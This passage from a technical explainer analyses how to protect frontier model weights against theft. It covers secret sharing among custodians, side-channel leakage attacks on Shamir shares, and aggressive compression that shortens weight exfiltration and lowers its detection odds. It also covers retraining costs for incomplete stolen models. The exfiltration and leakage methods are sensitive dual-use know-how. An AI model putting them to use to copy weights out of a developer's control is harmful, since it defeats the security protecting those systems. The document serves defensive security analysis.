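The custodians can also generate the private key without ever holding it in one place. Suppose the five custodians draw the random numbers 4, 9, 1, 10 and 5. Each shares its number among all five with Shamir's scheme and publishes 2 to the power of that number, modulo 23. The private key is the sum of the numbers, 29, or 7 modulo 11, which no custodian knows. Each custodian adds up the five values it received to get its share of the private key. The published values are 16, 6, 2, 12 and 9, and their product modulo 23 is the public key, 13. Feldman's check can catch a custodian that hands out inconsistent values.

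With this arrangement, a developer can encrypt a new data key for every version of the model without contacting the custodians, but needs three of them to open any version. The machine that receives the data key can still decrypt that version and keep it. Like Feldman's check, this scheme would fail against a large quantum computer, which a thief could use to decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted data key. Sharing the data key directly among the custodians avoids this risk.

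### Can weights be trained in pieces?

The custodians can create a private key jointly because it is a sum of random numbers. Model weights, by contrast, come from training, in which the best value for one weight depends on the others. Large training runs spread the work over many chips, but usually one organisation controls all the chips and saves the complete weights.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which no participant ever has the whole model. Each participant runs a few consecutive layers and passes the results to the next. A thief could still collect the layers one after another by rejoining under different names, so neighbouring participants regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out.

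Suppose a model has two stages, each held by a different participant, that multiply their input by 6 and by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. If the first participant doubles its weight and the second halves its own, the weights become 12 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. If they later repeat this with a factor of 5, the weights become 60 and 0.5. A thief who copied the first weight before these changes and the second weight after them has 6 and 0.5, which make a model that multiplies by 3. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single factors, and the participants discard each matrix after use.

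This resembles share refresh because pieces from different times do not fit together. In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the output. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3 percent. Long and colleagues also stitched together layers from different times and retrained the result. Reaching the target quality took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train from scratch.

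Sixty percent is a substantial obstacle, but it does not guarantee secrecy. Each participant can read its own layers, and a thief who breaches all the stages at about the same time gets a working model. A thief who steals pieces at different times may be able to calculate how they fit together if the same input can be processed at both times. The experiments were simulations on a single machine, and the method assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker can control a large fraction of them. Those assumptions are more plausible for a big network of volunteers than for five custodians. Nobody can inspect the whole model either, which Long and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for safety evaluations, and auditors would have particular reason to object.

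### Finding every whole copy

Ordinary training produces whole copies of the weights before the first custodian receives a share. The premise that no copy survives outside the scheme therefore holds only if the developer finds every copy and either deletes it or brings it under the scheme.

The first place to look for a readable copy of the weights is the checkpoints, which a training run saves so that it can resume after a failure. A checkpoint from the last few days may be nearly as good as the finished model. The training cluster could encrypt each checkpoint with the custodians' joint public key, but it would then need three custodians to decrypt one every time it had to restart. Developers would probably want to keep at least the most recent checkpoint readable.

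A popular model also runs as many identical replicas, each with a complete set of weights in memory. In the software that Zhu and colleagues built, decrypted tensors remain in memory after their first use, so loading the encrypted file creates a readable copy. PRIVATE.ME acknowledges that its product doesn't protect weights in memory. To speed up loading, the company suggests that the servers running the model store enough shares to rebuild it. A thief who broke into one of those servers could then rebuild the model without shares from the other clouds.

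Quantised versions, which store each weight in fewer bits, are easy to overlook because they are separate files, often made by a different team. Under the limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief could copy out a 4-bit version (0.5 terabytes) in about 500 days, compared with five and a half years for the full version.

Backups are harder to give up because split custody gives developers a reason to keep them. A developer worried about losing three key shares may put a complete copy of the key or weights in a safe. With the independent 5 percent risks used earlier, 3-of-5 sharing left a 0.12 percent chance of theft. Adding one such safe raises that chance to 5.1 percent, slightly more than with the safe alone. With ten whole copies at the same risk, the chance would be about 40 percent.

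The premise is therefore realistic for a retired model, if someone has tracked down its snapshots, quantised versions and backups. It is false for a model in everyday use, since every replica is a whole copy.

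## When a little leaks from every share

Perfect secrecy does not protect against a thief who learns a little about every share, for example from a machine's timing, power use or radio signals. Hwang, Maji and colleagues point out that such side-channel attacks have repeatedly defeated secret sharing by accumulating partial information from all the shares.

Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin defined this threat, local leakage, in 2018. Their definition can be put as a game.

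1. The thief chooses two possible secrets and, for each custodian, a rule that turns the custodian's share into m bits.
2. The dealer shares one of the two secrets.
3. The thief sees the m bits from every custodian and guesses which secret it was.

A scheme is resilient if no thief can guess which of two secrets was shared noticeably better than chance, whatever the secrets and the leakage rules. If the statistical distance between the distributions of the thief's observations under the two secrets is ε, the best thief guesses correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2.

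The leakage is "local" because each rule applies to a single share. *Bounds on the Statistical Leakage-Resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* (2024) also describes a narrower model, in which the thief reads individual bits from memory, and a broader one, in which a rule may depend on several shares at once. The broader model suits leakage from a machine that has already collected the shares.

The definition is strict in two ways. It allows any rule, including one that only malware on the custodian's machine could calculate. It also counts a scheme as broken if the thief can tell two secrets apart, even if the thief could never work out an unknown key.

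### One bit per share in a binary field

Common secret-sharing software handles a key one byte at a time, in a field of 256 elements. Addition in this field is XOR, the bitwise operation used in the two-holder scheme. Suppose a dealer uses a 3-of-5 scheme to share the byte 77, with the polynomial 77 + 50x + 21x^2 and the field's addition and multiplication. The first three custodians receive these shares.

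| | Number | In binary | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 106 | 01101010 | 4 |
| Custodian 2 | 125 | 01111101 | 6 |
| Custodian 3 | 90 | 01011010 | 4 |
| Secret | 77 | 01001101 | 4 |

For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the interpolation coefficients in this field are all 1, so the secret is the XOR of the three shares. The last bits of the shares are 0, 1 and 0, and their XOR is 1, the last bit of the secret. A thief who reads only the last bit of each share therefore learns the last bit of the secret with certainty.

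Most other groups of three have different coefficients, so the thief's rule has to multiply each share by its coefficient first. When a share is multiplied by a constant in this field, each bit of the product is the XOR of certain bits of the share, so every bit of the secret is still the XOR of one bit calculated from each of r shares.

*Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing with Constant Share Size* (2021) extends this attack to every linear scheme in such a field. Packed sharing and the plain weighted method therefore have the same weakness if the software works in bytes.

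The thief may not need to read a particular bit, because the power a chip draws often depends on how many ones it is handling. Biswas, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Leakage-resilient Secret-sharing against Hamming Weight Leakage* that if the secret is the XOR of the shares, the shares contain an even number of ones in total exactly when the secret does. In the table, the shares have 14 ones and the secret has four, both even.

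With enough custodians, one bit per share can reveal the whole secret. *On the Leakage of Massey Secret Sharing Schemes under Linear Computations* (2026) describes such an attack by Guruswami and Wootters, who were studying how to repair lost data in storage systems. The attack requires a custodian at every available point of the field. With 255 custodians and a threshold of up to 128, the thief can combine the same 255 leaked bits in eight ways, each giving one bit of the secret byte. Five custodians leak only five bits, too few to determine a byte.

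### Which half of the range?

Arithmetic modulo a prime avoids the exact attack on single bits because carrying and wrapping around mix the bits together, but it does not always prevent leakage. Suppose two custodians hold random numbers that add up to the secret modulo 11, and a thief learns only whether each number is in the lower half of the range (0 to 5) or the upper half (6 to 10).

| First share | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
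|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second share if the secret is 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second share if the secret is 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

If the secret is 5, the two shares are always in the same half. If it is 0, they are in opposite halves unless both are 0. The same pattern holds for the secrets (p − 1)/2 and 0 with any odd prime p, and when the secret is 0, both shares are 0 with probability 1/p. With a 256-bit prime, one bit from each share is therefore almost certainly enough to tell these two secrets apart.

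This attack also works on any 2-of-n Shamir scheme modulo a prime, if the rule first multiplies each share by its interpolation coefficient. It becomes less accurate at higher thresholds. The thief counts how many of r multiplied shares are in the upper half and checks whether the count is odd or even. The next table shows how often this identifies the right secret, given a large prime and the two secrets easiest to tell apart this way.

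| Reconstruction threshold r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief guesses correctly | 100% | 75% | 67% | 60% | 51% | 50.00000002% |

For r = 3, the secrets are about a quarter and three quarters of p. The number of shares in the upper half is odd three times in four with one secret and one time in four with the other. The advantage shrinks quickly as r grows, but it is still large for a few custodians.

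An attacker who reads bits directly from memory can also tell secrets apart if the dealer numbers the custodians badly. In a 2-of-n scheme modulo an odd prime p, suppose two of the custodians have the numbers 1 and p − 1. If the secret is 0, their shares add up to p (unless both are 0), so one share is odd and the other even. If the secret is (p − 1)/2, the shares add up to p − 1, so they are both odd or both even. The last bits of these two shares are therefore enough to tell the secrets apart.

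Drawing the custodians' numbers at random helps protect against leakage. Nguyen reports a proof by Maji and colleagues that Shamir's scheme can withstand the leakage of several memory bits per share at any threshold of 2 or more, provided the numbers are random and the prime is large enough. The proof does not cover arbitrary rules.

### Theorems for many custodians

Shamir's scheme modulo a prime can withstand the leak of one bit per share, computed by any rule, if the threshold rate r/n is high enough. In 2018 Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin proved that 0.907 was enough. Others lowered the figure in several steps to 0.668 by 2025.

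In October 2026, Nguyen proved resilience at a rate just below one half, and Sun and Wootters (2026) independently did the same in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*. A month later, Zhang, Wang and Kong (2026) reached a rate of 0.489 in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience*.

These proofs compare the leaked bits with what the same rules would produce from n independent random numbers. Any r − 1 Shamir shares are independent, so a pattern that reveals something about the secret must involve bits from at least r custodians. Many earlier proofs added up the strengths of all such patterns as if they always reinforced each other. When r is less than half of n, this total can be large even if the real leak is negligible, so that approach cannot prove security there.

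Nguyen and Sun and Wootters split the patterns into two groups. For patterns that leave out enough custodians, they use recent results on error-correcting codes to limit how many can matter. For patterns that involve nearly all the custodians, they show that each pattern's positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

All of these theorems apply only when n is "sufficiently large", and they don't cover five custodians. A 3-of-5 scheme has a rate of 0.6, well above 0.489, but one bit from each of three shares still lets a thief choose correctly between two secrets 75 percent of the time.

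Some of the explicit constants show how far the results are from that case. Nguyen's rate is 1/2 − 10^−14, which would lower the required threshold by one custodian only if there were 100 trillion of them. For δ less than 1/2, he also proves that a scheme with r at least (1/2 + δ)n can withstand the leakage of (δ/24)·log2 n bits per share, rounded down. This formula gives zero bits unless there are more than 2^48 custodians, about 280 trillion. Nguyen did not try to optimise the constant 10^−14, and the proofs are meant to establish what happens as n grows.

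A thief may also steal some whole shares and one bit from each of the others. Zhang and colleagues note that this is like attacking a smaller scheme. Each stolen share lowers both n and r by 1. With 100 custodians and r = 60, a thief who steals 20 shares faces a 40-of-80 scheme, whose rate of 0.5 is still above 0.489. If the thief steals 25, the rate falls to 35/75, or about 0.467.

With five custodians, the combination of a stolen share and small leaks from other shares is much worse. One stolen share turns a 3-of-5 scheme into a 2-of-4 scheme. If the thief can choose the rules for the later leaks after seeing the stolen share, one bit from each of two other custodians is enough to tell two possible secrets apart almost perfectly.

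Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin conjectured that any fixed positive rate is enough when n is large. The conjecture remains open, even for a rate of one third, though Sun and Wootters report that another group has proved it for most choices of the custodians' numbers. The threshold must still grow almost in proportion to n, because Nielsen and Simkin found a one-bit attack that works when r is about n/log n. Hoffmann and Simkin strengthened the attack so that it works even if random noise replaces a constant fraction of the leaked bits.

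### A few more bits

Attacks become much easier if each share leaks a few more bits. The attack in *Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) needs about log2 r bits per share, plus a constant. It always works on any scheme over a finite field in which custodians rebuild the secret by adding multiples of their shares.

Each rule rounds its multiplied share to a coarse position in the range. In the earlier 3-of-5 example modulo 11, the secret was 7, the first three shares were 3, 9 and 3, and their coefficients were 3, −3 and 1. Multiplying each share by its coefficient gives 9, 6 and 3 modulo 11. Suppose each rule divides the range into eight equal slices, numbered 0 to 7, and uses 3 bits to reveal which slice contains the multiplied share.

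1. The numbers 9, 6 and 3 lie in slices 6, 4 and 2.
2. The slice numbers add up to 12, which is 4 modulo 8.
3. Each multiplied share may be up to one slice above the start of its own slice, so their sum may be up to three slices above the start of slice 4.
4. The secret must lie in slices 4, 5 or 6, which contain the numbers 6 to 9.

The thief can now tell apart any two secrets half the range apart, since no three neighbouring slices contain both. The same 3 bits per share would work with a 256-bit prime, so a larger field does not stop the attack. A higher threshold adds more rounding errors, but the thief needs only one more bit per share when r doubles.

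The three shares leaked 9 bits in total, but the thief learned that the key lies in three of the eight slices, which reduces the uncertainty by only about 1.4 bits. The thief has not recovered the key.

### Quantum leakage

A quantum device could leak a qubit instead of a bit, and the thief could then measure all the qubits together. *Quantum Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Batra, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shamir's scheme modulo a prime withstands one leaked qubit per share if the threshold rate is above about 0.733. The result again holds for large n, and it assumes that the devices do not share entangled qubits, whose measurements can be correlated in ways that ordinary bits cannot reproduce.

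If r devices share a suitable entangled state before the shares arrive, a thief needs only one ordinary bit from each to distinguish any two secrets almost perfectly. Each device rotates its qubit by an angle proportional to its multiplied share. The angles add up on the shared state, so the total depends only on the secret. The devices then measure their qubits, and the thief checks whether the number of ones is odd or even.

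The attack works for every r, so a high threshold does not prevent it. But the thief would need to place quantum hardware at r custodians and keep it entangled until the shares arrived. For now, a thief with that much access would probably find it easier to copy the shares.

### How much of the key is left?

A thief who wants the model has to find the data key, which the dealer draws at random from 2^256 possibilities. Being able to tell two chosen keys apart is of no use to the thief. Min-entropy measures how hard the key is to guess. A key has b bits of min-entropy if the best single guess is right with probability 2^−b. If L bits leak in total, the average min-entropy of a random 256-bit key falls by at most L bits.

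1. Suppose the leaked bits let the thief guess the key on the first attempt with probability P.
2. A thief without the leak could invent L random bits and use the same method. The invented bits would match the real ones with probability 2^−L, so this thief would succeed with probability at least P·2^−L.
3. Without any leak, nobody can guess a random 256-bit key with a probability above 2^−256.
4. P is therefore at most 2^(L − 256).

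If 50 bits leak, at least 206 remain, and nobody can search 2^206 keys. This argument works for any number of custodians and any access rules. It also covers a thief who holds t whole shares, because those shares alone leave the key completely random.

The real loss is often smaller than L. Suppose each custodian in a 3-of-5 scheme leaks 10 bits, 50 in all. Even if the thief had two full shares, those alone would reveal nothing about the secret, so only the 30 bits leaked from the other three can reduce its min-entropy. At least 226 bits of min-entropy remain.

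The binary and prime attacks are consistent with this. In a binary field, 50 bits from each of three shares reveal 50 bits of the key. With the rounding attack modulo a prime, they reveal about 48. In both cases, the thief has to collect roughly as many bits from each of r custodians as he learns about the key.

The security proofs for some ciphers assume a uniformly random key, and a partly known key is no longer uniformly random. A simple precaution is to share a random 64-byte string and use a cryptographic hash of it as the data key. After 50 leaked bits, the string still has at least 462 bits of min-entropy. Each leak depends on a single share, so it can't include bits of the hash, which depends on the whole string.

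For a data key, a small one-off leak is therefore much less serious than the failures of resilience suggest, provided the leak stays small for as long as the key matters.

### When leaks add up

A share on a disconnected disk draws no power and gives off no signals. It leaks when a machine uses it, for example to rebuild the key or refresh the shares. How much a thief gains from each further use depends on what changes between uses.

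Repeating a measurement that always targets the same bits of the same share only improves accuracy, which matters when the signal is faint. If one noisy measurement conveys a hundredth of a bit, 100 of them can convey up to a whole bit. Gupta and Mahdavifar (2025) study such noisy leakage in *On the Security of Linear Secret Sharing with General Noisy Side-Channel Leakage*, and describe their work as a step towards closing the gap between theory and practice.

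If the thief can measure different bits each time, the total number of leaked bits grows with every use. At 10 new bits per share per use, the thief could copy a 256-bit share in 26 uses.

Refreshing the shares prevents the thief from combining bits of old shares with bits of new ones, but the secret stays the same, so anything the thief has already learned about it remains true. Suppose custodians share a 256-bit data key in a binary field and refresh the shares weekly, and a thief gets one bit from each of three shares every week. Those three bits reveal one bit of the key, and the thief can choose a different key bit each week. After 256 weeks, just under five years, the thief has the whole key.

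With arithmetic modulo a large prime, the odd-or-even attack on three shares reveals only about a tenth of a bit per week. At that rate, learning 256 bits would take about 50 years. A better rule might be faster, but a prime field seems the better choice even for five custodians.

Rebuilding the key only occasionally also limits the total leakage. If the developer had to collect shares every time it restarted a server, the total could grow daily. Using a new data key for each version of the model keeps the totals separate, and leakage about an old key stops once the custodians have erased its shares.

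Threshold decryption keeps the private key hidden, but the custodians calculate with the same shares each time they open a file, which gives a thief more to measure. Some newer schemes are designed to allow for this. In the post-quantum scheme by Arzaki and colleagues, the partial results that custodians release are themselves noisy leaks, and the security proof covers up to 2^64 of them. The random masks that hide each result must widen with the square root of the number of uses, so 2^64 uses require masks about 2^32 times wider, which adds 32 bits to every masked number.

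### Leaks from shares of the weights

Leaking 50 bits from a 2-terabyte share of the weights would not matter. The danger is malware that sends out gigabytes. The entropy argument still holds, but it is not very reassuring for weights, because a thief who is missing 90 percent of the model still has the other 10 percent, while a key with 206 unknown bits is useless to the thief.

This is the partial theft described earlier for block-by-block Shamir sharing. In the 3-of-5 arrangement, 200 gigabytes from each of three sites give 200 gigabytes of readable weights if the positions match. If malware at each of the three sites independently took a random tenth of the share, only about one position in 1,000 would be taken from all three, and the thief would recover 2 gigabytes. But the shares are all the same length and store the blocks in the same order, so the thief only has to give the three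 programs the same list of positions.

The thief could also take a few bits of every weight instead of all the bits of some weights. Suppose the weights are 16-bit whole numbers and the dealer shares them in a binary field. Malware at three sites multiplies each share by the site's coefficient and sends out the top four bits of the result. The XOR of the three outputs is exactly the top four bits of each weight, so the thief gets a coarse 4-bit version of the whole model, even though no site ever held a readable weight. Each site has to leak 0.5 terabytes, which takes 500 days at 1 gigabyte a day.

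Many developers store weights as floating-point numbers, whose leading bits hold the sign and the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude. Keeping only the first four bits of each number would approximate the weights poorly. The thief would do better to choose the sign bit and the exponent bits that vary most among the weights.

Larger blocks would not stop malware that can do arithmetic, because each bit of a secret shared over a binary field still depends on only one bit computed from each of r shares. Applying an all-or-nothing transform to the file before sharing it helps, because the thief then recovers only part of the transformed file. Encrypting the file first is simpler and makes the fragments useless without the data key.

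### Schemes that resist leakage

Cryptographers have also designed schemes to withstand local leakage. Nguyen mentions general methods that work for any access structure in which an authorised set stays authorised when custodians are added. A typical method adds a second layer to an ordinary scheme.

1. The dealer shares the secret in the usual way but does not hand out the shares yet.
2. For each custodian, the dealer draws a long random string and uses a random seed to condense it into a short one. The short string masks the custodian's share.
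3. The custodian receives the long string and the masked share.
4. The dealer shares the seed separately, together with an additional mask that the security proof requires, so that any two custodians can recover them.

No single custodian knows the seed, so a rule applied to one custodian's data cannot calculate the short string. Even if a few bits about the long string leak, the short string still looks random and the mask still hides the share. When enough custodians meet, they recover the seed, remove the masks and rebuild the secret.

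Withstanding 1,000 leaked bits per custodian would require a long string of about 190 bytes for a 256-bit data key. Including the masked share and a share of the seed, each custodian would store roughly half a kilobyte instead of 32 bytes. The extra storage is small, and the protection does not depend on having many custodians, unlike the guarantees proved for Shamir's scheme.

More seriously, such schemes need not be linear. Shamir's scheme is, so custodians can refresh their shares by adding sharings of zero, or use the shares for threshold decryption. With masked shares, they may have to remove the masks first, which exposes the ordinary shares again. Batra and colleagues also describe schemes that resist quantum leakage as more complicated than Shamir's. A thief who steals two whole shares would also know the seed and could use it to choose the next measurements. Some constructions deal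 with thieves who adapt in this way, but they are more complicated still.

Biswas and colleagues offer weaker protection with a simpler design. They keep a linear scheme in a binary field but choose the coefficients so that the number of ones in each share reveals nothing about the key. Their schemes require every custodian to take part, so losing one share would make the key unrecoverable.

Ordinary Shamir sharing modulo a large prime, with random custodian numbers and a hashed 64-byte secret, is probably enough for a data key split among five custodians who rarely use their shares. Leakage-resilient sharing makes more sense if they use their shares often.

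This method is a poor fit for the weights themselves. To withstand a leak of 100 gigabytes from each 2-terabyte share, each custodian would need to store a long string of at least 2.1 terabytes as well as the masked share. Together, the five custodians would store more than 20 terabytes, about twice as much as with ordinary weight sharing and six times as much as with dispersal.

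## How much part of a model is worth to a thief

Ramp schemes and splits by layers can let a thief obtain part of a model, which may be valuable on its own. The developer's loss depends on which part leaks and what it would cost the thief to replace the rest.

### Four ways to lose half a model

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored as 16-bit whole numbers, and a thief obtains half of the 2 terabytes.

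| What the thief has | What it is probably worth |
|---|---|
| The leading 8 bits of every weight | Almost as much as the whole model |
| The last 8 bits of every weight | Nothing |
| All the weights in half of the layers | Something, after expensive retraining |
| Half of the weights in every layer | Possibly a lot, after cheaper retraining |

The thief gets 1 terabyte in each case. Measured by entropy, the last 8 bits might even be the greater loss, because they are closer to random than the leading bits.

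The fourth row is the least certain because it relies on a prediction that Martic and colleagues did not test. They expect a model to recover easily when some weights are missing from every layer, because dropout, a common training method, randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

How the dealer cuts the weights into blocks therefore matters in a ramp scheme. If one of two blocks held the leading bits of every weight, a weak ramp scheme with t = 1 and r = 3 could let some pairs of custodians read that block and run the model.

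### Coarse copies of every weight

Developers quantise models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work quickly. A thief can accept a version that needs days of repair before it works. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further a thief could compress a model by accepting that delay.

1. They cut each layer's weights into short groups and sorted similar groups into clusters. A codebook lists one typical group per cluster, so the thief only has to send the codebook and each group's cluster number. With groups of eight weights and 256 clusters, for example, this takes 8 bits per group, or 1 bit per weight.
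2. They subtracted the typical group from the real one and compressed the remainder in the same way, up to four times.
3. To restore the model, they rebuilt the approximate weights from the codebooks and trained them further on public text.

They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then repaired it by training it on 1 billion tokens (pieces of words), about 0.01 percent of the amount used in the original training. The repaired model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 1.6 percent lower than the original's. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

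Brown and colleagues also model the risk of detection. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The next table applies this formula to the trillion-weight model, with a limit of 1 gigabyte a day and a 1 percent daily chance of detection.

| Bits per weight | Size | Time needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
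|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 5.5 years | 2 in a billion |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 500 days | 0.7% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 144 days | 24% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 12.5 days | 88% |

RAND's advice to assume 4 bits per weight now looks too optimistic, although the result at 1.15 bits comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than this one. The evidence for a somewhat larger model, Qwen2-7B, is harder to interpret. At 1.52 bits per weight, it scored 48.5 on MMLU, compared with 34.0 for an existing compression method and 25 for guessing. However, its repair used only 50 million tokens.

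The last row is much more speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits per weight might be enough for Llama-3-70B because the average squared error in its weights stayed very low, but they didn't report how well the model performed at that size. If weights were independent and followed a bell curve, a copy with 0.1 bits per weight would have at least 87 percent of the squared error of a copy that set every weight to the average. The error may be low partly because larger models tend to have smaller weights, which makes any error in them look small.

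This kind of compression requires readable weights. A single Shamir share looks random, so malware at one custodian can't sort it into meaningful clusters. If the scheme uses a binary field and a thief has malware at three sites, the thief could collect chosen bits of each weight, as described earlier, but couldn't choose the clusters that make such small copies work. Aggressive compression is therefore most dangerous on the machines that run the model and at any custodian that holds some layers in readable form.

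Brown and colleagues also tried three defences and preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that helps investigators trace a stolen copy. The watermark takes few resources, but it doesn't stop the copy from working.

### Recovering a model by degrees

Some schemes are designed to let small groups recover an inferior model. In progressive recovery, the model improves as the group combines more shares. Shan, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a scheme in *A Neural Network Model Secret-Sharing Scheme with Multiple Weights for Progressive Recovery*, partly for commercial uses in which customers pay different amounts.

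A simple way to get this effect is to share the leading 4 bits of every weight with a 2-of-5 scheme and the other 12 bits with a 3-of-5 scheme. Two custodians could then rebuild a 4-bit version of the model, and three could rebuild it exactly. This might suit a seller who offers a basic and a premium version. For a developer worried about theft, the combination is little better than 2-of-5 alone, because the 4-bit version may be all the thief wants. It also saves no storage, since each custodian still holds 2 terabytes.

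### Completing a model with a missing layer

If custodians hold different layers, a thief who breaches some custodians gets exact weights for part of the model and nothing for the rest. In 2018, Martic and colleagues studied how much training it takes to fill such a gap, which they called the model completion problem. They assumed a strong attacker who has every weight outside the gap and all the training data (or the simulator, for a game-playing agent).

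Their measure compares the cost of retraining with the cost of the original training:

hardness(α) = the smallest expected value of C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α) over all available retraining methods

Here C(ℓ) is the number of steps the original training took to bring the model's loss, or error, down to ℓ, and C′(ℓ) is the number of steps retraining takes to do the same. The target depends on α, the fraction of the original improvement that the thief wants to recover:

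ℓ_α = α · (best loss) + (1 − α) · (loss before any training)

Suppose training reduced a model's error from 100 percent to 40 percent. For α = 0.9, the target is 0.9·40 + 0.1·100 = 46 percent. If the original training reached 46 percent after 60,000 steps and a thief can reach it after 3,000, the hardness is 5 percent. If the full training took 120,000 steps and the thief needs 48,000 to match the original model's final error, the hardness for α = 1 is 40 percent. Hardness can never exceed 100 percent, because the thief can always start again from scratch.

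Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three game-playing agents, A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA. They reset one layer or small block of each model to random values and retrained the model, in most cases adjusting all the weights and in others only the reset ones. The table gives the median amount of retraining needed for full recovery in four of these tests, using whichever method needed less.

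| Model | Layer reset | Fraction of all weights | Cost of full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First convolutional layer | 0.1% | 39% |
| AlexNet | Second fully connected layer | 65% | 41% |
| A3C | First convolutional layer | 0.6% | 66% |
| A3C | Main fully connected layer | 93% | 33% |

In AlexNet, replacing two thirds of the weights took about as much effort as replacing a thousandth of them. In A3C, replacing the tiny first layer took twice as much effort as replacing the layer that held nearly all the weights. The first layer's position seems to have mattered more than its size, since every later layer depends on its output.

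Fully recovering ResNet50 took about 35 percent of the original training, whichever part was missing. But reaching 90 percent of the original improvement took only 2 to 15 percent of the training first needed to get that far. A thief who can accept a slightly worse model may therefore avoid most of the training cost.

The game-playing agents were often harder to complete because they learn from their own play, and an agent with a missing layer plays badly. Rainbow needed about 70 percent of its original training when it started with an empty memory, but only 39 to 52 percent when it kept a store of games played by the intact agent. A thief who could query or record the original model might get a similar advantage.

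The 40 percent figure is an upper bound on the hardness, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and thought that much faster ones probably exist. A thief could have completed these models with that much retraining, but the experiments didn't establish the minimum needed.

The training schedule may also explain part of the result. Training usually starts with large adjustments to the weights and later switches to smaller ones, and a model often improves sharply just after the switch. For ResNet50, the switch in retraining came after 20,000 batches of data, a third of the original 60,000, and full recovery came at about 35 percent. For AlexNet, the second switch came after 45,000 batches, or 37.5 percent of the original 120,000, and full recovery usually came at about 40 percent. Recovery to the 90 percent target came at exactly 50 percent in every AlexNet test, which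 matches the first switch, made after 60,000 batches in training and 30,000 in retraining. An earlier switch might have made recovery faster, and the shared schedule may be one reason why large and small layers needed about the same amount of retraining.

The experiments also removed less of the model than a thief might lack under split custody. Martic and colleagues removed one layer or block at a time, but if five custodians each held a fifth of the layers, a thief who breached three of them would lack two fifths of the layers. Recovering that much would presumably be harder, but their results do not show how much harder. A real thief may also lack the training data, which their definition assumes is available.

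Even so, 40 percent would be a weak defence for a frontier model. Forty percent of GPT-4's estimated $78 million training cost is about $31 million, which many governments and large companies could afford.

### Layers stolen at different times

A thief who breaches one custodian after another may eventually collect all the layers and have none left to retrain. Unextractable Protocol Models, from Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research, address this with the cancelling changes described earlier. In a real network, each participant passes on a long list of numbers, so each change requires a matrix.

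1. One participant draws a random invertible matrix T, i.e., a matrix whose effect can be undone by another matrix, T^−1.
2. It multiplies its last weight matrix, V, by T, which scrambles the numbers it passes on.
3. The next participant multiplies its first weight matrix, U, by T^−1, which unscrambles them.
4. Both participants erase T and T^−1.

The model works as before, because VT · T^−1U = VU. Suppose the first participant passes on the pair (3, 1) and the second, whose weights are (2, 4), calculates 2·3 + 4·1 = 10. If T is a quarter turn, which changes (a, b) into (−b, a), the first participant now passes on (−1, 3) and the second's weights become (−4, 2). The result is still −4·(−1) + 2·3 = 10. A thief who combined the first participant's old layers with the second's new ones would get −4·3 + 2·1 = −10.

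After many changes, the thief would need the product of all the matrices drawn between the two thefts. Participants know the matrices from their own time in the system, so Long and colleagues make newcomers wait two steps before receiving any layers.

This protection is stronger in language models because each layer's input is added to its output, which ties together the changes on both sides of the layer. A thief therefore needs every part of the model from within three consecutive steps. Suppose five custodians hold one part each, and every month a thief has an independent 1 percent chance of reading any given part. If the weights never change, the thief has a 17 percent chance of collecting all five parts over ten years. If the custodians change their weights once a month, the chance of getting five compatible parts in that time is about 0.0003 percent, according to the formula of Long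 and colleagues.

This comparison assumes independent breaches and a 5-of-5 arrangement, in which losing any one part would make the model unusable. Extra copies would solve that problem but give the thief more places to steal each part from.

Besides adding a small delay, the method uses about 10 percent more memory on the graphics chip. In the 16-bit formats that models commonly use, rounding errors from repeated changes to the weights built up until the test models became unusable. To prevent this, each participant has to keep a more precise copy of its weights on disk, apply every change to that copy, and load a rounded version onto the chip.

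### The cost of repairing stitched layers

The earlier figure of at least 60 percent for repairing a stitched model depends on how Long and colleagues measured quality. They used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The stitched model, made from layers of Llama-3.2-1B, started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model. The target was 20.

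The 60 percent therefore refers to the cost of reaching a perplexity of 20, which is far less than the cost of Meta's whole training run. A perplexity of 20 is also a modest target. The largest GPT-2 model that Long and colleagues trained reached about 24 on the same collection of text after only 1.9 billion tokens, although the two models divide text into tokens differently. The experiment does not show what restoring the original quality would cost.

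The layers in this test were also mismatched at every boundary. If five custodians each held a fifth of the layers, there would be only four boundaries between the parts, and the layers within each part would still fit together.

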